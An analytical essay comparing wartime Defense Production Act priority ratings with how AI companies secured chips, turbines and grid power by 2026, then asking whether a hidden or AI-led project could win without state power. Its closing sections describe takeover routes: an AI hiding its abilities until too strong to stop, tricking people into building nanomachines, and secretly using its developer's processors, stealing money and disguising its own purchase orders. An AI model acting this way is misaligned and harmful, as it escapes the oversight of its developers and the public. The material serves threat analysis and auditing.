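Supporters of broad powers mainly cite emergencies. *Economic Security Is National Security*, an essay in the journal *American Affairs*, credits the Act with speeding up the supply of ventilators, protective equipment and vaccines during the pandemic and with helping to end a shortage of baby formula. When people are dying, waiting for high prices to draw in new producers may take too long. Some supporters also want to use the Act for slower-moving problems. The Roosevelt Institute's *Trump Wields the Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (2026) criticised the Sable order but proposed using the same law for every kind of energy.

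That proposal is close to what the Act's critics fear. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a law made for war has become a general tool of presidential intervention, and that both parties stretch the meaning of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. R Street, a free-market think tank, adds in *Stop Misusing and Abusing the Defense Production Act* that such use rewards political connections over productivity, though it accepts the Act where the market fails to meet a real security need.

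The events of 2026 give the critics a good deal of support, especially on subsidies. Biden's officials used Title III for clean energy and Trump's used it for gas and oil, and both said these were essential to defence. The criticism applies less to the hundreds of thousands of routine military orders, which rarely cause public disputes. It also doesn't settle the main question about emergency use, which is whether the people pushed back in the queue, such as Horizon's patients, should get something in return.

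The reform bill before Congress, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 2031. It would allow the President to use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, but would loosen section 303 by raising the cap on the fund to $2 billion and removing the need for an act of Congress above the spending threshold. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April.

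The new condition on Title I might be less restrictive than it appears. Trump had declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, so the Sable order could probably have met the condition.

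## What AI companies have obtained by paying, 2023–2026

Since 2023 AI companies have been buying scarce equipment without priority ratings, and without price controls to stop them from outbidding other customers. This comes close to a cleaner test than the wartime record provides of whether money can do what the AAA rating did. If it can, these companies should be able to get processors, turbines and electricity before customers who ordered first.

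### The size of the spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes the figures from the companies' earnings releases and calls. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a total without SpaceX of more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level two years earlier.

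American gross domestic product (GDP) was about $224 billion in 1944 and is roughly $32 trillion in 2026, which gives these shares for the Manhattan Project and the five companies:

| Spender | Annual spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, mid-1944 rate | $1.2 billion | 0.5% |
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | up to $205 billion | 0.6% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | about $170 billion | 0.5% |
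| Meta, 2026 | up to $145 billion | 0.5% |
| SpaceX, 2026 | up to $88 billion | 0.3% |
| All five companies | up to $828 billion | 2.6% |

Amazon alone is spending a larger share of national output than the bomb project did at its height. The table slightly overstates the companies' spending relative to the bomb project's, because their totals include warehouses and rockets and some of the money goes abroad. But comparing their full-year forecasts with the project's busiest period has the opposite effect. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the spending of the four largest companies at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate they would spend 2.6 per cent of GDP in a year even without SpaceX.

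The bomb project took only a small part of military spending, whereas the five companies' capital spending in 2026 is more than four fifths of the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence. In many of the markets where these companies buy, other buyers now have to match their bids.

They also depend on investors in a way that Groves did not. All of the five except Microsoft spent more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors feared that the spending would not be profitable.

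### Processors and memory chips

Nvidia designs most of the processors that AI companies use. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Nvidia's results that "cloud GPUs are sold out", meaning that firms renting out its processors had none to spare. The software firm VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call that month lists power, financing, memory and chip-making capacity as constraints.

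Supply then grew very fast. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's sales to data-centre customers were $107.6 billion, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. Higher prices may account for part of the increase, but customers were plainly getting much more equipment. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75 per cent, so a product that cost $25 to make sold for about $100. Some of the difference pays for research and design, and some is probably a premium that buyers pay when supply is short.

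Nvidia gets a place in its own suppliers' queues mainly by promising to buy. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the company's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026, more than a year's revenue. Rising costs had also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next financial year.

One of these agreements is expected to take nearly two years to deliver the added capacity. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced a multiyear agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the thin layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer. Under the agreement, Kinsus would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Kinsus expects to start production in the second half of 2027 and to have the additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028. An AAA order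 would have worked faster, but it would not have added any capacity.

The agreement resembles a private version of a section 303 grant, except that Kinsus is reserving its new capacity for Nvidia, so rival chip designers may wait just as long after the expansion is complete.

Google's commitments are even larger. At the end of September 2026 it had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capital spending for the year, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The company told investors it had signed multiyear agreements to secure equipment, buildings and energy. A supplier with such a contract can build a factory with some confidence that it will sell the output. But if demand for AI disappoints, Google may have to pay for things it no longer wants.

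Memory chips offer the clearest example of a displaced customer. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three largest makers, announced that it would leave the consumer business it ran under the Crucial brand so that it could better supply its larger customers. People who build their own computers lost a supplier, though no official had ruled that data centres mattered more. They had no contract for Micron to break and nobody to appeal to.

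### Gas turbines

Many data-centre developers want their own power plants, and gas plants are usually the quickest to build at that scale. A few manufacturers make the turbines, and GE Vernova has the largest backlog. The company took over General Electric's power equipment business, so its backlog is in a sense the successor to the queue that Groves had to get through in 1943.

A buyer can pay GE Vernova to reserve a production slot and turn the reservation into a firm order later. According to GE Vernova, its backlog and reservations grew from 62 to 83 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. (A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the total had reached 100 gigawatts by the end of March 2026 and 116 by the end of June, when the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

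Jaffe (2026), writing for the energy-training company EUCI, found that backlogs had also grown at the other big makers, to 69 gigawatts at Siemens Energy and 35 at Mitsubishi. In the same quarter, GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts and signed up 20 more. It aimed to produce 20 gigawatts a year by autumn 2026. At that rate, 116 gigawatts would take nearly six years to build.

Delivery dates were a bigger obstacle than price. In October 2025 GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, agreed that an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt for American turbine orders was a fair picture of the market, according to Utility Dive. A gigawatt at that price costs $2.5 billion, less than Alphabet spends in a week. Even if Alphabet offered twice as much, it might still have to wait until 2031 unless another customer sold it an earlier slot.

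High prices had not led the maker to expand without limit either. Strazik said that October that he did not yet see a justification for going beyond 20 gigawatts a year. A manufacturer that doubles its factories for a boom may have to pay for idle ones afterwards, so long commitments from buyers matter more to it than a premium on one order.

Late in 2025 the large cloud companies held about a third of GE Vernova's paid reservations, if the news aggregator Particle News summarised Strazik's remarks correctly. Utilities and other customers had therefore paid for most of the places in the queue. The new orders and reservations in mid-2026 came from Brazil and Qatar as well as the United States.

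An AAA order delayed customers who were already waiting, whereas a reservation delays those who order later. When a cloud company reserves a turbine for 2030, the buyers ahead of it keep their places. But a town utility that finds in 2026 that it must replace an old plant may now have to wait five years for a turbine, partly because richer buyers planned further ahead. The utility gets no compensation, though it has not lost anything it had already secured.

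### Transformers and electricians

Data centres also need transformers and switchgear to bring in power at the right voltage. Particle News put the large cloud companies' orders for GE Vernova's electrical equipment at about $900 million in the first nine months of 2025. GE Vernova also agreed to pay about $5.3 billion for the half of the transformer maker Prolec GE that it did not own, to gain control of more supply. Buying a factory does not increase the country's supply of transformers unless the new owner enlarges it. *GE Vernova* (2026), a report on the German financial site FinanzNachrichten, puts the company's total orders in the third quarter of 2026 at $29.3 billion, up 96 per cent in a year.

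Electricians are harder to secure in advance. A developer can reserve a turbine for 2031, but an electrician hired today may take a better offer next month. An apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, so higher pay moves electricians between sites long before it produces new electricians. An employer who loses them has to raise wages or finish late.

Of all the scarce inputs, electrical labour has probably changed least since 1944. Like today's data-centre builders, the War Department had to persuade electricians, but its contractors had to keep to official wage rates. Data-centre builders can pay more, but they cannot easily get the government to appeal to other employers to lend their electricians.

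### Waiting for the grid

Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. The cut was small relative to a budget of about $170 billion, but Microsoft had the money and could not spend it on time.

Electricity connections are one of the most common causes of delay. PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale power market for more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered PJM to change its rules, citing "significant delays" in connecting new power plants and new customers, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. Data-centre developers had begun building next to power plants to get electricity sooner.

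The same order required PJM to create options for customers willing to accept more limited service. According to the legal news site Mondaq, one of these supplies power only when the system has some available, and cuts off its customers before those with firm contracts. A data centre that generates most of its own electricity might accept those terms to avoid expensive grid upgrades and years of delay. The Manhattan District never had to offer anyone that kind of bargain.

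Developers also inflate the queue for grid connections, much as wartime agencies inflated their requests for steel. They propose the same data centre to several utilities before they choose a site, and the energy commission has warned that planners may count it more than once. PJM screens large requests for duplicates and for projects unlikely to go ahead, and even an honest developer with a site and a customer has to wait during the screening.

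### Permits, bills and local opposition

President Trump tried to shorten the wait for federal permits with an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. Developers usually also need zoning approval from a town or county and the cooperation of a utility that answers to state regulators.

States have used that power against them. In the summer of 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium in New York on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that the biggest cloud companies build. She said she wanted to keep New Yorkers from paying for transmission lines and other works built for customers who might never arrive. Less than three months before the moratorium, the federal government had issued its Defense Production Act determinations on the grid. Sofi (2026) compares the two decisions in *The Political Constraint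 on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*.

The grid operator PJM holds auctions up to three years ahead to secure enough generating capacity, and its customers bear the cost. The market's independent monitor calculated that the 2027–28 auction brought in about $16.4 billion, and that removing data centres from the demand forecast would have cut the total by $6.5 billion, or 39.6 per cent. The difference is about $97 for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it. About $6.2 billion of it came from forecast new demand rather than data centres already in operation.

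The monitor largely held supply constant, although more power plants might have met the same demand at a lower price. The calculation may understate the effect, because an agreed minimum price stopped the modelled total from falling further. Even so, it seems likely that AI companies' plans have raised other people's electricity costs before many of the buildings exist.

In March 2026 the large technology companies promised to build, bring or buy the power they need and to pay the full cost of the infrastructure that serves them. If they keep that promise, money will solve part of the problem by compensating the people affected, which wartime priority ratings usually did not do. Sofi doubts it will be that simple. Federal regulators oversee the wholesale market, states oversee most household rates, and no institution can decide across both who should bear the cost if the expected demand doesn't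 appear.

### Buyers whom the law excludes

Chinese AI companies have the money to buy Nvidia's processors, but the United States restricts which ones Nvidia may sell them. According to VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 call, Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter. Sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, came to about $50 million in the quarter. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that its forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

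Export controls explain only part of that gap, since the summary also mentions stronger competition within China. But however much a company offers, it can legally buy the controlled processors only if the governments along the supply chain allow the sale. A Chinese buyer can try to pay a smuggler, rent processors in another country or buy a domestic chip, each with its own cost and risk.

### Data centres behind households

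The October 2026 power order ranked data centres below other users of electricity. The grid operator PJM expected high demand that month while many power plants and transmission lines were out of service for maintenance. It applied for emergency powers on 11 October, and the next day Energy Secretary Chris Wright granted them for 13 to 16 October under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) says that PJM could direct backup generators to run as a last resort, and estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported that the order covered "large-load customers".

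It was at least the seventh order of this kind for PJM in 2026, counting one extension; the Department of Energy had issued the first on 26 January. The July extension, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), gives the terms in full. It would have worked as follows:

1. PJM runs short of power and uses up its ordinary remedies, including payments to customers who agree to use less.
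2. Before it declares the highest level of alert, at which it may have to cut off ordinary customers, it can direct backup generators at data centres and other large sites to start.
3. The owners must comply. Generators that serve defence sites, hospitals, emergency call centres, waterworks, gas pipelines and similar facilities are exempt.
4. PJM reports to the department within a day which generators it used.

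In its applications, PJM put homes ahead of data centres. In May PJM (2026) asked for data centres to use their own generators "instead of grid power" so that it could avoid cutting off homes. In June it asked the department to make clear that utilities could help carry out an order by disconnecting large customers from the grid. On the evening of 2 July PJM nearly had to use the authority it had been given. Backup generators ran in Florida during a cold spell in February, according to the American Public Power Association (2026), though not necessarily at data centres.

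Hanford had first call on Bonneville's electricity in 1944, but the orders of 2026 put companies building AI behind households. The demotion is mild, because a data centre with working generators can keep computing on its own fuel, and the July order allowed for recovery of costs. The earlier order, in May, affected only large customers with backup generation, Utility Dive reported, so it did not require anyone to shut down. A longer shortage, or one in which the generators ran out of fuel, would show how far officials were willing to restrict data centres' power.

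### 1942 and 2026 compared

By paying, AI companies have obtained far more equipment than the Manhattan District ever did and have induced suppliers to build plants. Paying has worked much less well for moving a single late order to the front of a full queue within weeks. A company that foresaw its needs in 2023 could manage without jumping the queue, but one that discovered in 2026 that it needed a turbine for the following spring probably could not. The District made many of its purchases at similarly short notice.

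AI companies buy openly in a peacetime market, and the federal government generally favours their expansion. Suppliers know who they are and can judge whether to borrow against a ten-year promise from them. No large war programme is using rated orders to compete for the same factories. The companies' success is therefore weak evidence of what a buyer could obtain if it lacked wealth, a well-known name or official support.

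| | 1942–1945 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What orders the queue | Government ratings, then delivery dates | Contracts, paid reservations and order dates; grid operators' rules for electricity |
| Who can jump it | The Manhattan District, with an AAA rating or a directive | A buyer with a government-rated order; a rich buyer can reserve later output or pay for new capacity |
| Who loses | Customers already waiting, usually without compensation | Later and poorer buyers, and some electricity customers through their bills |
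| Who can reverse the result | The War Production Board, the military command or the President | Investors, state governments, energy regulators and federal officials |

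## Whether an AI-led project could do without the state

Paying works well for AI companies that order equipment years ahead and badly for anyone who needs it next month. That weakness suggests an argument that a private or hidden attempt at a decisive project would fail:

1. A technology that gives its owner a lasting advantage over all rivals needs large industrial inputs.
2. Those inputs are scarce, and other buyers want them.
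3. Only command authority, the legal power to make firms serve one customer before others, can secure them fast enough.
4. A private company or a hidden group has no command authority.
5. Its project therefore fails, or takes so long that somebody else gets there first.

The conclusion follows well enough if the premises are true, but the premises treat two tasks as one. The first task, building a very capable AI, takes processors, memory, electricity, buildings and skilled people. The second is for the AI to build whatever gives the decisive advantage, and the resources needed for that depend on what it builds. A software weapon might need almost nothing more, while a missile defence good enough to make other countries' missiles useless would need factories, metals and test ranges.

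The Manhattan Project spent far more on producing material for the bombs than on designing them. In Brookings' breakdown, Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent of the money, while Oak Ridge and Hanford took more than 80 per cent. An AI that did all of Los Alamos's work for free would have saved very little, unless it had also found a way to enrich uranium and produce plutonium in smaller plants.

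### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state involvement in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his long online essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any cognitive work a person can. He thought the AI laboratories and cloud companies would probably merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps under defence contracts. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

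Few of his reasons concern supplies. He thought no private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese espionage effort without help from American intelligence agencies. He did not want a chief executive or a non-profit board to control what would at first be the most powerful military weapon in the world. He also expected the hardest safety decisions to come within a single chaotic year, too quickly for ordinary regulation. He feared that a company would get its chips and succeed, then let the result be stolen or handle it badly.

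*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar case. It warns that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, but adds that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. In early December 2026, with two years left in Aschenbrenner's forecast, the leading laboratories had not merged and were paying for their data centres with money from customers and investors.

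The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, asked for command authority. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the Commission thought the two countries were about even in technology overall, and that the United States led in AI models but China was working on many fronts to catch up. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a DX rating, the higher of the two in today's priority system, for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

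Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, criticised the proposal in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. He found no argument for it elsewhere in the report of nearly 800 pages, and suspected that somebody had inserted it to test public reaction. He explained that a DX rating would put the government first in line for Nvidia's processors, space in existing data centres, electrical transformers and anything else it judged necessary, though it would not let the government seize private property. He also doubted that the United States would win a race in which governments directed industry, and quoted the analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication on the AI industry, called the Commission's evidence "threadbare".

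Ball also questioned whether AGI would require data centres costing $100 billion, and the companies' spending since then has made that doubt look weaker. His main complaint still holds, because the Commission did not show which orders were late or whose orders were delaying them. The Manhattan District's officers had to show both when they applied for an AAA rating.

A DX rating for the whole AI industry might also do little to help it get processors. AI and cloud companies already place most of the orders for Nvidia's best chips. If all those orders carried the rating, Nvidia would have to sort them by delivery date, and the companies would gain little, much like the District's own contractors at Thordarson. The rating would help more with turbines and transformers, where it could move a data centre's order ahead of a town utility's. It could also put one AI company ahead of the others,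 but officials would have to choose which company to favour.

### Winning by better design

Long before the current spending on AI, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would need anything like Groves's industrial base. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the size of the winning project would depend on the route it took. Copying a human brain in software would need large laboratories, but AI might lack only a final insight that a small team could have. If the AI then improved itself fast enough, its project could dominate the world before anyone caught up. In one of his scenarios, the AI hides its abilities while it prepares, and acts openly only when it is too strong to stop.

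Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a more specific route in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). His imagined AI works out how proteins fold and designs some that assemble into tiny machines. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then pays or tricks somebody into mixing the vials that arrive by post. The resulting machines build better ones. The AI needs no priority rating, because the orders are small and the laboratories fill similar ones every day.

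In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many modest improvements spread across many organisations, so a small group should not be able to get far ahead of everyone else. So far, the leading AI models have come from companies with enormous computing budgets rather than from small teams. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

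The rest of Yudkowsky's story is much less tested. AI programs now predict the shapes of most proteins well, which was his first step, and biologists use them to design new proteins. Those designs still need rounds of laboratory testing, and nobody has gone on to build machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that no existing AI is as capable as the one he imagined.

Better design could have reduced the industry needed for uranium enrichment, but not eliminated it. A designer who had known in 1942 which method would work could have spared the atomic programme from building at least one huge plant. The programme's leaders also abandoned the gas centrifuge during the war. Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needs for the same enrichment, according to the World Nuclear Association. A good centrifuge in 1942 would have avoided much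 of the District's trouble with blowers and power, but the District would still have needed thousands of precisely machined rotors from the same crowded workshops.

A technology that needs few inputs is decisive only if it also gives a lasting advantage. A cyberattack might do great damage using only computers, but a country that loses its electricity for a month still has its nuclear submarines. An AI or a group that only wanted to cause harm could therefore manage with much less industry than one that wanted to stay ahead of every rival.

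### Whether intelligence can replace chips

An AI that did research more cleverly might get by with fewer processors. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how much computing a researcher could save in one way, by choosing experiments well. They wrote eight new problems in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data for language models. A human or AI researcher described an experiment, and a separate AI wrote the code and ran it on a single Nvidia H100 processor. The researcher used the results to plan the next experiment, up to a limit of 40 hours of processor time. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

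Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard. At this ratio, a result that takes the best expert 40 hours of processor time takes the model about 17. The 95 per cent range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied widely from problem to problem. Jaffe and Sherburn were more confident that the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

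A group with a hundredth of its rival's computing for experiments could keep up if it used that computing 100 times as efficiently. If its efficiency advantage started at 2.3 times and doubled every three months, it would get there in about 16 months, but only if the rival kept relying on human experts. If both used the same AI, the rival would keep its hundredfold lead. The companies with the most computing also build the best models and can use them before anyone else. A model that gets more out of each processor also gives its owner a reason to buy more processors.

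The test was also easier than work in a real laboratory, because every problem came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no recent acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn found no central component new to the literature in 540 final submissions from the models. Nor did they find one in the human experts' submissions, so the test offers little evidence either way about Bostrom's final insight.

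Some of the saving may also just replace one kind of computing with another. When Opus 5.0 had to think longer between experiments, it used experimental computing an estimated 38 per cent more efficiently, a gain within the margin of error, but each run cost 53 per cent more in total.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development across a whole laboratory. AI had automated parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published the same month, reported that Google credited Argon's unusually good score to more computing and organisational investment.

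By late November, however, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality and speed of the Gemini 4 releases, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). He may have been describing progress made after the October report, or help that had not yet changed the overall pace. The October finding probably deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it came from a formal assessment of the whole research process.

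The result from *TasteVal* and Google's finding can both be right. Suppose better-chosen experiments can speed up only 30 per cent of a laboratory's timetable, and the rest goes on large training runs, meetings and waiting for equipment. Making that 30 per cent 2.3 times as fast saves only 17 per cent of the total time.

A project that could not buy more chips might still hope that its AI would keep improving its own software. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this requires the algorithms to at least double in quality each time the research effort on them doubles, with the number of chips unchanged. The project can then run at least twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and they produce the next doubling. If each doubling of effort makes the algorithms only 1.6 times as good, the gains shrink to about 1.4 times in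 the next round and 1.2 in the one after, and progress stops when the algorithms are a little over four times as good as at the start. If each doubling of effort makes them 2.3 times as good, every round brings a larger gain than the last until something else limits progress.

Estimates from past research suggest that the true value is quite likely above two, but they are uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into a published forecasting model, which they called a naive extrapolation, the probability of runaway progress from better research judgement alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. A hidden group would depend on such a loop more than anyone, because it could not openly buy more chips when they were scarce. But to start one, it would need a model good enough to do the research and enough chips to run many copies of it.

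### How fast AI could expand industry

Since 2025, several researchers have asked how quickly capable AI could enlarge the physical economy. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages:

- AI directs human workers, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots, doubling their number about once a year.
- Very small machines build things to order and may copy themselves faster still.

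The tenfold estimate in *The industrial explosion* comes from multiplying three rough guesses: workers become twice as productive, organisations run three times as well, and twice as many people do manual work. The product is 12, which the essay rounds to about 10. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) concludes from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

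Growth at that rate would shorten long queues much more than short ones. If GE Vernova's turbine output doubled every year from 20 gigawatts, the company would clear its backlog in about two years and four months instead of nearly six years. At the invented pump plant, the new customer with an AA-3 order would get his five pumps after about 4.8 months instead of 5.5. Rapid growth would therefore greatly reduce the need for a priority rating if a buyer can wait a couple of years, but would barely help one who needs a part next month.

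Growth alone would not help a small project catch up either. A country with a fifth of the world's output that doubled its production every year, while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, would produce more than the rest of the world combined after just over two years. That might be decisive even without a new weapon. A hidden group producing $1 billion worth of goods a year and growing at the same rate would take about 17 years to reach that point, and it could hardly stay hidden for long.

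The result is very different if machines can copy themselves much faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits that natural resources might impose. At that rate, the small group would need only about four months. A small project's chance of winning by outbuilding everyone therefore depends heavily on how quickly the smallest self-copying industrial system could double. Whoever starts with the most factories has the advantage if doubling takes a year, but whoever starts first could have it if doubling takes a week. Weekly doubling would probably need machines like the ones Yudkowsky imagined, which do not exist.

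Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth, and whether a country that came second in building AGI could still end up with the strongest industry. One likely reason for such an advantage is that these governments can clear land and override local objections. New York's moratorium on large data centres shows how much easier it is to stop a project in a country where states have their own powers. Command authority might therefore matter more for using a capable AI than for building it.

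### When a delay matters

Whether a supply is fast enough depends on how quickly rivals can get theirs. If every AI company has to wait until 2031 for a new turbine, the wait may slow them all without changing their relative positions. The delay becomes dangerous if one competitor has command authority or reserved its turbines much earlier.

Command authority is most useful when a project's needs cannot be predicted, as was often the case for the Manhattan District. AI companies have avoided much of this problem because they keep building more of something they already understand. They know years ahead that a data centre will need chips, transformers and power.

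If an AI invented a new technology, nobody could have reserved the parts for it in advance. Its best alternative would be to design the machine around parts that are already plentiful, and a very capable AI might be good at that. Otherwise it would face a queue for parts like the one Groves faced.

### An open company

An open company can buy whatever is lawfully for sale, including the labour of most of the world's AI researchers. If it places orders with suppliers early, it can build the AI while rarely needing to command anybody. It far more often needs permission from utilities, local planners and the federal government. Binder notes that the American government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. A government can therefore slow even a company that already has all the processors it wants.

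If the company then wanted to turn its AI's designs into a weapon, it would need factories, dangerous materials and test sites, and probably licences for all of them. It could offer to pay other manufacturers, but it could not force them to drop their existing customers. The government would be the obvious partner and buyer.

*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, gives a reason the government might leave an AI company in private hands. If AGI is an input to thousands of different products, as electricity is, the government can protect its military secrets without controlling the whole AI industry. It could keep the weapons programme secret and buy the AI from a company that also serves hospitals and banks.

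Outsiders can easily follow the company's spending through its accounts, planning applications, power contracts and construction sites. From these they can estimate how much computing it has, but not what its best model can do. They could see a large data centre without knowing that the company was keeping an exceptionally capable model for its own use.

### A company with state backing

IFP's *Special Compute Zones* describes one possible bargain between a company and the state. The government would help finance new power plants and speed up permits, and in return AI and computing firms would commit to protecting their technology from foreign adversaries. The zones could be on federal land, where local governments have limited control, or near existing nuclear plants and coal plants that are about to close. The company would mostly get permission and electricity. It could also get rated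 orders if it had a suitable government contract, and it would need them mainly for the few parts that could delay everything else.

The state's money would be its least important contribution, because the largest technology companies together already spend a much bigger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project did. But the state could pool rivals' processors for a single training run, which no one company could easily arrange while the others hoped to win. Pooling the processors of five equally equipped companies would give the project five times the computing power any of them had alone.

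In return, the company would have to accept officials' views on who could use its models and for what, the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Government backing would also help conceal what the company's purchases were for, because an official could vouch for an order without explaining it, as the District's Liaison Office did. The huge data centre would be much harder to hide, and a foreign intelligence service that found it on guarded federal land would have good reason to investigate further.

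### A hidden human group

A hidden group could rent processors, but the more it rented, the harder it would be to stay hidden. The table's rental price for an H100, $2.50 an hour, comes from *TasteVal*. Its figures also use an assumed power draw of about 1.4 kilowatts for each processor, including its share of servers and cooling, and 1.2 kilowatts for an average American home.

| H100 processors | Rent for a year | Power | Homes using the same power |
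|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $22 million | 1.4 MW | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | $219 million | 14 MW | 12,000 |
| 100,000 | $2.2 billion | 140 MW | 120,000 |

A thousand rented processors would be hard to notice among a large cloud company's other business, especially if the group rented them under several names, though the company could still see who was paying and roughly how the machines were being used. A hundred thousand processors would draw nearly half as much power as the lines into Oak Ridge could carry, and a group that wanted its own building for them would have to apply to a utility and wait. Newer processors do more work per unit of power, so the table would understate what a group with the latest equipment could do.

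Heavy power use alone no longer reveals a secret project, because so many companies now run large data centres for ordinary reasons. The group could set up as another AI firm, much as the District's ordinary orders looked like those of an army camp. It could also save most of the cost of training by starting from a published model such as Kimi K3, although Jaffe and Sherburn did not consider that model to be at the frontier when it came out.

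The group's main weakness is that it could not ask the state for help when a part was late. It could not apply for a rating or have an officer certify the order, because any official able to do either would first want to know who was asking. It would have to order everything early, pay whatever the seller wanted or do without. That might be possible while it was building the AI, but it would be much harder if the AI then designed something that needed special materials or machinery, because unusual purchases can reveal a project's purpose, as the District's need for Geiger tubes might have done.

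Recruitment would be a further risk, because the group would have to hire from a fairly small field, in which colleagues notice when several good researchers stop publishing and will not say where they work.

### An AI acting without permission

An AI acting without permission inside its developer's data centre might not have to buy anything at first, because it could try to use processors the developer had already paid for. One per cent of a 100,000-processor site would give it 1,000 processors. The site's power use would barely change, since those processors would otherwise have been running other jobs. Utility records, satellite photographs and purchase orders would therefore be nearly useless for detecting it. The evidence would be in the developer's own records: jobs nobody had scheduled, missing processor time, or large files leaving the data centre.

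Outside the data centre, the AI would need money, which it might earn or steal, and somebody to sign leases and receive deliveries. It could hire people under a false name, as in Yudkowsky's story, but any of them might become suspicious or talk. The more physical equipment it wanted, the more helpers it would need. If it tried to build its own factories, it would face the same queues and danger of discovery as a hidden human group.

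The AI could have no command authority of its own, but it might use somebody else's. The Liaison Office did something similar when it relied on officials' trust to equip the Canadian reactor without telling them about the reactor. An AI that handled purchasing for a trusted company or government department could slip its own orders in among hundreds of genuine ones. To catch these, an auditor would have to check what each item was for, not just whether the buyer had the right to order it.

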